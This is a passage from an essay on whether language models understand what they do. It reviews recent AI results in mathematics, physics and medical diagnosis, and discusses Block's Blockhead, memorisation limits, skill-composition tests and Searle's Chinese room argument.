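When three-dimensional space rotates about a vertical axis, points in the horizontal plane through the origin move but stay in that plane. Mathematicians call such a plane an invariant subspace of the rotation. The same idea applies to a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. One can picture its points as endless lists of numbers. The lists that start with zero form an invariant subspace of the operator that puts a zero at the front of every list, because it turns each of them into another list that starts with zero.

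The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on such an infinite-dimensional space has an invariant subspace. A bounded operator cannot stretch lists by more than some fixed factor. The subspace must be closed, meaning it contains the limits of its sequences, and it must be neither the whole space nor the single point zero. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, where lengths are defined but angles need not be. The question stayed open for Hilbert spaces, and in 2023 two preprints, one by Enflo, argued that the answer was yes.

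The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had constructed. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of the Lean proof. The auditors rebuilt it from the source files, ran it through three separate kernels, and unfolded the definitions to check that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof failed, as it should have. Without that word the claim is false, because applying an operator repeatedly to one point generates an invariant subspace too small to fill the space. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has since published a walkthrough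 of the construction for human readers.

A computer can find a counterexample by trying one candidate after another if each candidate is quick to test. Here, though, the proof has to rule out infinitely many subspaces, which no finite list of trials can do. The result is also harder to attribute to repetition, because a model that repeated the two preprints' conclusion would have given the wrong answer.

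### Physics calculations and diagnoses

Two theorems are a small sample, and both come from fields where a proof can settle whether a result is correct. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports a broader test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a well-defined answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than three dollars.

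Several of those answers looked wrong at first because they disagreed with the human solutions, which turned out to contain errors. These cases are stronger evidence than the others, since a model cannot copy a correct answer from a key that has the wrong one. The score measures only final answers, and a faulty derivation can produce a correct number, although it is hard to see how that could happen 49 times out of 50.

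Medical problems are less tidy. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which generalist physicians and MAI-DxO, a system Microsoft built around language models, worked through simulated cases. They did not receive all the facts at the start, so they had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order before settling on a diagnosis.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
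|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians did better on typical cases than on the very hard ones, while the system's score hardly changed. This is possibly because the journal's cases often involve rare diseases, which a generalist may never have seen but which appear in a model's training text. That would be a real advantage in diagnosis, but it would come partly from having more facts available. The journal also prints the diagnoses, so a model could be recalling the answer unless the case is newer than its training text.

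The comparison also favours the machine because a hospital would send many of the hardest patients to specialists. And the simulation doesn't require anyone to notice that a patient looks frightened or to persuade a patient to accept a test. The study is good evidence that such a system can choose questions and combine the answers, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a physician at the bedside.

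### Many attempts and a strict checker

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that nobody in his field would forget the day, but he also noted the success rate of under 10 percent. A sceptic can therefore say that the model makes many attempts, a checker rejects the bad ones, and the public sees only the rest.

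How much this explains depends on when the checking happens. Suppose a proof has fifty steps, and each step has ten plausible continuations, only one of which is right. Someone who guesses blindly will find the whole proof once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, so 4 billion attempts would almost certainly fail, just as 4,000 would. If a checker tests each choice as it is made, the same person needs at most 500 tries.

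Lean gives less help than that. It rejects invalid steps but doesn't identify which valid steps lead to a proof. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, only 42 percent of the October results had a complete Lean proof, though OpenAI was still adding formal versions after the release. OpenAI said that most results came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, which is enough for many false starts but too few for blind search. If the model rejected most of its own bad ideas along the way, doing so was part of its skill.

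The filter does matter for reliability. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day over a sign error, and Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files did not state the theorem their paper announced. A mathematician's failure to solve a famous problem is only weak evidence of poor understanding, whereas handing in a wrong proof with complete confidence is stronger evidence. We would therefore want to know how often the model recognised that it was stuck on the other 3,600 or so problems.

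### Whose question, and whose idea?

People posed all the problems. Impagliazzo and Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and two decades of work by others showed why it mattered. Even when a model works with "no human input", someone presumably gave it the problem. This takes less credit from the model than it might seem to, because a doctoral student who solves a problem the supervisor chose still earns the degree, and nobody doubts that the student understands the solution. But understanding a field includes seeing which questions are worth asking, and solving someone else's problem is no evidence of that ability.

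In other cases people supplied the method too. Fortnow saw that a newly published construction would answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s, and had Claude work out the details and write them up. The physicist Nathaniel Craig describes a similar division of labour in OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, where GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea into a detailed proof. In the terms of Chen, Grimm and colleagues, these results belong to a distributed system of person and model. They show that the model can carry out a plan, which is a considerable skill, but Fortnow came up with the plan in his case, so it is evidence of his abilities rather than Claude's.

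Headlines don't reliably show how people and models divided the work. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) gives a mathematician the main credit and describes Claude as helping, while the 3-SAT paper treats the mathematicians as Claude's helpers. The prompts would be more informative because they would show whether someone gave the model a hint, but OpenAI published them for only ten of its October results.

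It can be hard to settle how much of a discovery is a language model's work, as a dispute in biology shows. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied, in the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude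 on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Two groups can find the same thing independently, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with 3-SAT. But either of the explanations Mestre raised would reduce the model's credit. If the idea had come to the model from Copenhagen, the agents would have shown only that they could find something once they knew what to look for. If Anthropic's own biologists had steered the search, they would have decided where to look. Either way, nobody knew in early October what the enzymes did. Finding a pattern in DNA is an achievement, but understanding the system would mean knowing how its parts work together and what they do for the cell.

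### Tasks that a machine can check

Nearly all the problems so far have had answers that can be checked with a program or an answer key. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

Training probably accounts for part of this gap. When a program can check the answers, developers can let a model try a problem thousands of times and reinforce whatever led to success. No program can reliably check a choice of research question or a legal strategy. Part of the gap may also exist because a model's progress is harder to see when experts disagree about, for example, what makes a good legal strategy.

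The gap is awkward for the argument from skill because explaining is largely open-ended. A kernel can verify a proof, but it cannot judge whether an explanation makes the reason clear. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept it, but according to Novaknown nobody can explain why it works. The Lean files for the invariant subspace problem have 3,753 lines, and Badea could turn the argument into a form other mathematicians can follow. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. People still lack an understanding of those manuscripts, and a finished proof does not settle whether the model has one.

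The argument's premise therefore holds for one group of skills. The best models can solve new, well-posed problems in mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics, including some that every expert had failed to solve, and they can carry a long argument through without help. Some of these models are internal to the companies, so their results do not necessarily apply to publicly available chatbots. Diagnosis also belongs in this group, though the evidence comes from a simulation and is limited by that. Proving a theorem does not show that a model can choose good questions, explain a subject well or avoid mistakes on simple tasks, so those skills need separate evidence. Anyone who claims that a model understands the theory of computation should follow the 3-SAT proof with an oral examination, starting with why the result does not help solve the travelling salesman problem.

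## Could the right answers come from memory alone?

Candidates in an oral examination don't know the questions in advance, but one who had memorised a good answer to every possible question would pass without understanding the subject. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that works this way, now often called Blockhead, and used it to argue that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence. Nobody could build Blockhead, but language models raise a more practical worry, because they are trained on so much text that a correct answer may come from something very similar in it.

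### A machine with every reply ready

Block argued against defining intelligence by behaviour. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. The simplest such definition is that a machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test, but this makes intelligence depend on the judges. They may be gullible enough to accept a simple program such as ELIZA, or so suspicious that they reject a thinking machine because of its odd style.

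Block therefore improved the definition before he attacked it. In his version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". He left out the judge, and granted for the sake of argument that someone could say in purely behavioural terms what makes a reply sensible. He required only the capacity because a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to seem stupid, can be intelligent without acting intelligently. A well-known objection to behaviourism is that a good actor can show every sign of pain without being in pain. The improved definition avoids this objection, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

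Block designed his machine to do exactly that. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is enormous but finite. Imagine that a large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. The machine then works as follows:

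1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge answers with C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it meets the definition, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, his games are no longer evidence that he is good at chess.

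Block considers the machine unintelligent because all it does is compare strings of letters and read out the next one. He says it would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so his objection doesn't depend on who wrote the replies. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, Block would credit the machine with the intelligence, not the engineers. This matters for language models, because nobody writes their replies for them.

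Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. It excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as the tape machine's, so a thinker need not work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours. He says that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" the tape machine lacks, but suggests that it may involve applying general principles of learning and problem-solving.

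### The reply from size

The obvious objection is that the tape would be too long. Suppose a conversation allows only ten sensible tokens at each step. There are then 100 possible conversations of two tokens and 1,000 of three. For a hundred tokens, or about 75 words, there are 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

The machine could save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might say, instead of every sensible reply. If the judge supplies half the tokens, this reduces 10¹⁰⁰ conversations to 10⁵⁰, but doubling the length of the conversation brings the number back to 10¹⁰⁰. Block estimates that an hour-long test, with a hundred sentences and 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

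In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a test such a machine could pass if it used the whole universe as its memory. He assumed that it could store one bit in every cube of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which gives fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, because much of it is predictable, so there are roughly 2ⁿ likely texts of n characters. Since 2⁶⁷⁰ is more than 10²⁰⁰, a table of every likely text of 670 characters, or about 140 words, would not fit in the universe. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table of every likely text of about 800 words would not fit.

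A memory that large would also be too slow, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for this delay and lowers the limit from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds in a Turing test.

Even with these limits, a machine could pass from memory if it happened to have stored replies to the few questions the judge asks. Shieber therefore adds a sampling argument. Suppose a judge picks k questions at random and the machine answers at least three quarters of them sensibly. A machine that could answer fewer than half of all possible questions would do this well with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing can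 therefore almost certainly answer an enormous number of questions it was never asked, too many for any stored list to cover. But the calculation requires random questions, and real judges often make small talk, for which a much shorter list might be enough.

Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that a lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each further remark multiplies its size. A program that gives the right answers with a reasonable amount of memory must work in some other way. Many of Searle's critics say that we could explain its success only by supposing that it has representations of abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

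Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. It implies that two programs with exactly the same behaviour could differ in whether they have minds, because one needs exponentially more memory than the other. He draws a more modest conclusion from the table, which is that some program could in principle pass a Turing test of any fixed length, since the table is finite. Anyone who thinks computers can never pass must therefore base the argument on the time and memory they would need.

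### A room for adding numbers

Nobody knows what a compact program would have to contain to hold a conversation, so it is hard to judge whether it would need concepts or could rely on tricks. Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* therefore replaces Searle's Chinese room with a simpler one. A person who cannot add sits inside and receives sheets of paper, each with twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A tells the person to go to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and so on through all twenty numbers, and to copy out the number printed there, which is the sum.

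This person is not adding. But Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. When Levesque wrote, the largest book anyone could build would have had about 10²⁰ entries, and the chance of it containing the answer to a random sheet would have been 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B is "more like a pamphlet", with a table of the sums of single digits and a few rules for working through the columns from right to left. Given 47, 85 and 36, the person combines 7, 5 and 6 to get 18, writes down the 8 and carries the 1, then combines 1, 4, 8 and 3 to get 16, which gives the answer 168. The book works for all 10²⁰⁰ possible sheets, and a small change extends it to longer lists and longer numbers. Levesque concludes that anyone who learns Book B learns to add.

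Levesque also considers a book that uses a device that stores the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. The person looks up one pair at a time and combines the results. He counts this as addition too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. A system can therefore rely on a very large memory and still have a general method, as long as it breaks new problems into parts it can look up.

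The argument is convincing for sums. Because a complete table is impossible, it is hard to imagine any way of getting every answer right that we would not call a method of addition. Levesque extends the conclusion to Chinese, arguing that conversation is far more complicated than addition and so should be even harder to fake. That is plausible, but he admits that we can only describe vaguely what a book for Chinese would contain.

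Even in the simple case, the need to save space can show that a system has a general method without showing that it understands why the method works. Levesque allows that the person with Book B may never have heard of addition and may not realise that the symbols stand for numbers. That person can solve new cases, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list, but cannot explain why one carries the 1.

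### Does mere possibility matter?

Block had anticipated the objection from size and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If someone defined mammals as furry animals, a furry lizard would be a counterexample even though there are no furry lizards.

Block also doubted that physics rules out the machine. If matter somewhere in the universe were infinitely divisible, the tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that physics limits the information in any region of space, however finely its matter can be divided. More practically, Block suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as most of us, since Basic English has only 850 words and real people get bored and ramble during long tests. This might work for small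 talk, but a chemistry examiner would mark a rambling answer wrong.

A behaviourist could try to save the definition by requiring that the system not need exponentially growing memory. Shieber defends this condition by arguing that it only rules out memorising. Block replies that anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns how the system produces its answers. Block is right, and Shieber grants that the machine is conceptually possible. If a lookup table that could pass any chemistry examination of limited length would still understand nothing, the constitutive version is false as it stands, and its defenders must add a requirement about what happens inside the system.

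Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is as stupid as it seems. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could run it on every possible input and store the results in a table, without any programmers inventing replies. McDermott says we should grant the table whatever mental states we grant the program, because the table is only an optimised version of it. This makes the toaster comparison less obvious. But one could say that any thinking happened while the program computed the entries, and that the table only plays back the results, as a recording of a lecture does.

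The evidential version does not depend on settling this, because a table that nobody could build does not explain what actual machines do. McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who similarly hold that Turing was not defining "think", so he needed his claim about the imitation game to be true only in the actual world. Pruss (2024) would build this restriction into the test by limiting the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a human's. Shieber concludes only that Block's objection fails, not that passing the test proves intelligence.

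### How much can real models store?

A language model has a fixed number of weights, so we can estimate how much it could memorise. Millière and Buckner point out that models are not literally Blockheads, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. But models also reproduce some training passages word for word.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues measured models' capacity to memorise. They trained models on random strings because a model can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns. Random strings have no patterns, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have stored information about it. The models had up to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on ordinary text, models memorised until they reached this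 capacity and then relied more on patterns that also held for new text.

If the same figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. A training text of 15 trillion tokens, at four characters per token and one bit per character, would contain about 60 trillion bits. The model could store at most about one part in two thousand of that text, so it could not answer questions from a complete copy.

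That is still a large memory. At five bits per word, 29 billion bits correspond to nearly 60,000 books of 100,000 words each, and a model with a trillion parameters could hold more than a hundred times as much. Knowing the total limit also doesn't help much in judging whether a model remembers a particular passage. A well-known exam question may appear in the training text hundreds of times, which makes the model much more likely to remember it. The measurements are evidence that a model doesn't memorise everything, but a high score on an old chemistry exam could still come from memory.

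### Can a model combine skills in new ways?

One way around this difficulty is to ask for so many different things that the training text cannot contain examples of them all. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal treat each piece of text as drawing on a few randomly chosen skills. Larger models make fewer prediction errors, and Arora and Goyal show that, on their assumptions, errors must then fall for combinations of skills as well as for single ones. A tenfold increase in scale should roughly double the number of skills a model can combine with the same competence. However, the theory assumes that fewer prediction errors mean greater skill, which is part of what a sceptic disputes.

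Arora, Goyal and others then designed a test called Skill-Mix. They picked a few skills at random from a list of about 100, picked one of 100 subjects, and asked a model to write a few sentences about that subject that displayed all the chosen skills. In one task, the model had to write a short text about duelling that contained a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. Language models graded the results, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

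The number of possible tasks grows quickly. There are (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ways to choose five skills from 100:

| Skills combined | Combinations for each subject | Combinations for 100 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 495,000 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 16,170,000 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 7,528,752,000 |

Most models of the time had trouble with more than two or three skills, but GPT-4 succeeded at some of the tasks with five. Because the test chose combinations of skills at random, a model's success rate on the sample suggests a similar rate across all 7.5 billion combinations, much as in Shieber's argument.

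The total of 7.5 billion combinations does not by itself show that the combinations were new, because ten trillion words of training text would contain 200 billion passages of fifty words. Whether a combination is likely to be new depends on how rare it is. Suppose that each skill occurs independently in one passage in 100, and that one passage in 1,000 is about duelling. A given set of five skills then occurs in a passage about duelling once in 10¹³ passages, so only about one such combination in fifty would appear anywhere in the training text. But if each skill occurs in one passage in ten, every such combination would appear about 2,000 times. The designers therefore also reported scores with the most common skills left out.

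Skill-Mix is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the best models, but researchers have since tested whether models can learn to combine skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), Zhao and colleagues trained two smaller models on texts that GPT-4 had written with one, two or three skills. The models then became better at combining four and five, and at combining skills that the training examples had left out. This is hard to explain as copying, since the additional training contained no texts with four or five skills. The models may have met all the skills separately in their original training, though, so the result doesn't show that they can invent new ones.

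A passage with a metaphor and a syllogism also shows little about whether its author understands duelling. The proofs that models produced in 2026 test combination more strictly, because a proof has to connect many steps and one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument.

### Filling in between examples

A more careful sceptic accepts that models produce new text and solve new problems, but thinks they do so by interpolation. This means handling a new case by its similarity to training examples, in a region those examples cover well. Extrapolation means handling cases in regions with few or no examples. According to Millière and Buckner, the sceptic expects models to interpolate well but often fail to extrapolate. LOOK-UP with its rule for averaging is a simple case of interpolation.

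Interpolation is a much better rival explanation than Blockhead, because an interpolating system can be small enough to exist. Beckmann and Queloz add that one model can combine different mechanisms, so it may recall one answer, guess another from a superficial pattern and work out a third by a general method. We therefore have to ask the question about particular tasks, since a model could interpolate in organic chemistry and have a general method for arithmetic.

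The best evidence against interpolation comes from experiments in which researchers control what a model has seen. In one that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, as in "the keys are here". The models still chose the right form of the verb when many words came in between, as in "the keys to the cabinet are here". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would have chosen "is". Researchers could test addition in the same way, by training a model only on short numbers and then giving it much longer ones. Someone who had learned Levesque's Book B could add the longer numbers without further instruction.

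Evidence can also support the sceptic. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes a name or an irrelevant detail, it probably relied on the familiar wording. Millière and Buckner report that such small changes often make performance collapse.

It is hard to say what counts as similar. Two questions about whether a molecule is polar may share almost no words but have the same solution, because both molecules are bent. If similarity means similar wording, a model that answers both correctly has gone beyond its examples. If it means the same underlying structure, the model may be interpolating, but so is a chemistry student who recognises that an unfamiliar molecule behaves like water. Recognising that structure is a large part of understanding chemistry. Sceptics therefore need to specify before a test which kind of similarity they mean, or they can call any success interpolation.

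Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem contradicted the two preprints on the question, but Claude may still have combined techniques from other papers. A sceptic who calls that interpolation has to explain why a mathematician who solved the problem in the same way would not also be interpolating.

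## Can running a program ever amount to understanding?

The American philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that no computer understands anything just by running a program, whatever the program is and however well it performs. Language models are programs, so if he was right, no chemistry exam could show that a model understands chemistry, even if the model solved new problems by a general method instead of memorising answers.

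### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, readers will say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could also answer no because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people do. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

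To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another by their shapes. They call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

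Searle concluded that a computer running the same program understands no Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He accepted that understanding has degrees, and said that he understood French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he said that neither he nor the computer understood Chinese even slightly.

Searle's objection goes further than Block's because it applies to every program, whatever kind of processing it uses. He says he could follow "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. His argument therefore also threatens functionalism and any model-based account under which a program could understand falling objects by containing the right formula.

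### Syntax and semantics

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the argument in a formal version:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

Syntax here means rules that apply to symbols because of their shape, such as "print a 0 and move one square to the left". Semantics means what the symbols are about. The same program could work on symbols that stand for share prices or for chess moves. A thought, by contrast, is about something in particular, such as an election.

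Searle's argument depends mostly on its third premise. *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply by the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) in the same issue of *Scientific American*, attributes 90 percent of the argument's force to this premise, since it says nearly the same thing as the conclusion. Supporters of strong AI think that enough syntax, organised in the right way, does produce semantics. They therefore have no reason to accept the premise as an axiom, so the story of the room has to provide one.

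The first premise is ambiguous, because "program" can mean a set of instructions or a machine carrying them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports David Chalmers's parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle's answer is that cakes owe their crumbliness to flour and butter, but a program can run on silicon chips, water pipes or a man with a rule book, so it cannot depend on what any one of these materials does. These systems share only a pattern of causes, in which one state leads to the next. Functionalists think such a pattern could be enough for understanding, but Searle disagrees.

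### Could something other than the man understand?

The most common objection to the Chinese room is the systems reply. Its proponents accept that the man understands no Chinese, but point out that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. They say the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although none of its neurons does.

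Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system but still not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle argues that the system cannot understand anything the man does not, since it is now only a part of him.

That last step is doubtful, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Jack Copeland points out that something in our brains solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even if we could never solve them ourselves. Searle replies that the Chinese part of the man would be nothing like the part that understands English. The English part knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. Searle's reply may be true, but it assumes what he set out to prove, since his opponents think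 that a complex enough set of rules would amount to knowing what the symbols mean.

Searle also warns that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. A stomach has inputs, outputs and a process in between that one could describe as a program, so it too would understand. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that all information processing is understanding. But supporters of the systems reply need only claim that some programs produce understanding, and no stomach can answer questions about a story.

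The virtual-mind reply holds that the running program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. David Cole defends this reply by noting that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle's height or breakfast. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, with different memories and opinions, and deny knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if anyone understands these questions, it is neither Searle nor the room as a whole, because one mind could not both know and not know Chinese.

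Cole is right that we cannot learn whether such a mind exists by asking the man. But consistent answers in a distinct voice do not show that it exists either. A novelist can write two characters who know different things without creating two minds, and GPT-4.5's success at playing a shy 19-year-old in the Turing test is no evidence that such a person existed. The virtual-mind reply shows that the man's ignorance does not rule out a second mind, but we would need some other reason to believe in one.

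### Robots and water pipes

Other critics agree that the program in the room understands nothing, but think that a different machine could. According to the robot reply, the computer needs a body with a camera, arms and legs, so that it can deal with real hamburgers. Searle says this concedes that understanding is more than handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

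Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the computational theory of mind, objected that Searle's Chinese room shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong link between symbols and the world, and that another kind of link might work. Whether words need such a link to be about things is a separate question.

The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as that person reads a story. Its supporters argue that if the simulation does not understand the story, neither does the speaker. Searle responds by imagining that the man in the Chinese room operates a set of water pipes instead. The man looks up which valves to open, each pipe junction corresponds to a synapse, and the right answer comes out. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the simulation copies the formal pattern of the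 firings but leaves out what matters, the brain's power to produce mental states.

This example is weaker than the original because Searle knew that he did not understand the symbols in the first room, but has only a strong sense that a system of pipes cannot understand. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had a similar sense about machines in general around 1700. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and said that a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would also find nothing to explain a perception, yet brains do understand, so if the argument from the pipes worked, it would wrongly rule out understanding in brains too.

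### Other minds

The other-minds reply resembles Turing's answer to Jefferson. According to this reply, we judge by behaviour whether other people understand Chinese, so we must judge a computer in the same way. Searle responds that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand. He thinks it cannot be just a program and its output, because the Chinese room has both without understanding.

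This is a fair answer to someone who identifies understanding with behaviour, but it does not address the more modest claim that behaviour is evidence of understanding. Searle himself partly accepts that claim. He says that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would give up that belief once we learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did. But learning this should change our minds only if programs cannot produce understanding, so Searle's reply again depends on the third premise.

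Some critics also argue that, because natural selection favours animals for what they do, it could never have favoured understanding if a system without it could behave in exactly the same way. The existence of understanding would then be a puzzle. The puzzle is not very deep, because understanding might be the brain's way of producing behaviour that a machine could produce in another way. Similarly, flapping wings are useful to birds even though propellers can also produce flight.

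### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They object that his argument could not establish this, and illustrate the point with an argument of the same form about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. Suppose a critic had replied:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
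3. Forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor enough to produce it.

To support the third premise, the critic describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. By Maxwell's theory this should produce electromagnetic waves, and so light, but the room stays dark. The critic is wrong because the magnet does produce waves, but the man moves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, for them to be visible.

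The comparison shows that a premise can seem obvious, have a vivid example behind it and still be false, but not that Searle's premise is false. Searle can also answer that a magnet produces waves by its physical nature, whereas a program has no physical nature of its own. Physicists could confirm that light consists of electromagnetic waves by checking that these waves behave as light does in every respect. Nobody has a theory of understanding good enough for a similar check, which is a reason for caution on both sides. Churchland and Churchland themselves thought that traditional programs would probably never think, because such programs were too unlike brains, but they had more hope for neural networks.

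### What are the symbols in a neural network?

Searle thought his argument applied equally to neural networks. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and who each do the work of some of the network's units. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the gym as a whole to learn what any Chinese word means. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had a similar idea in his 1961 story "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

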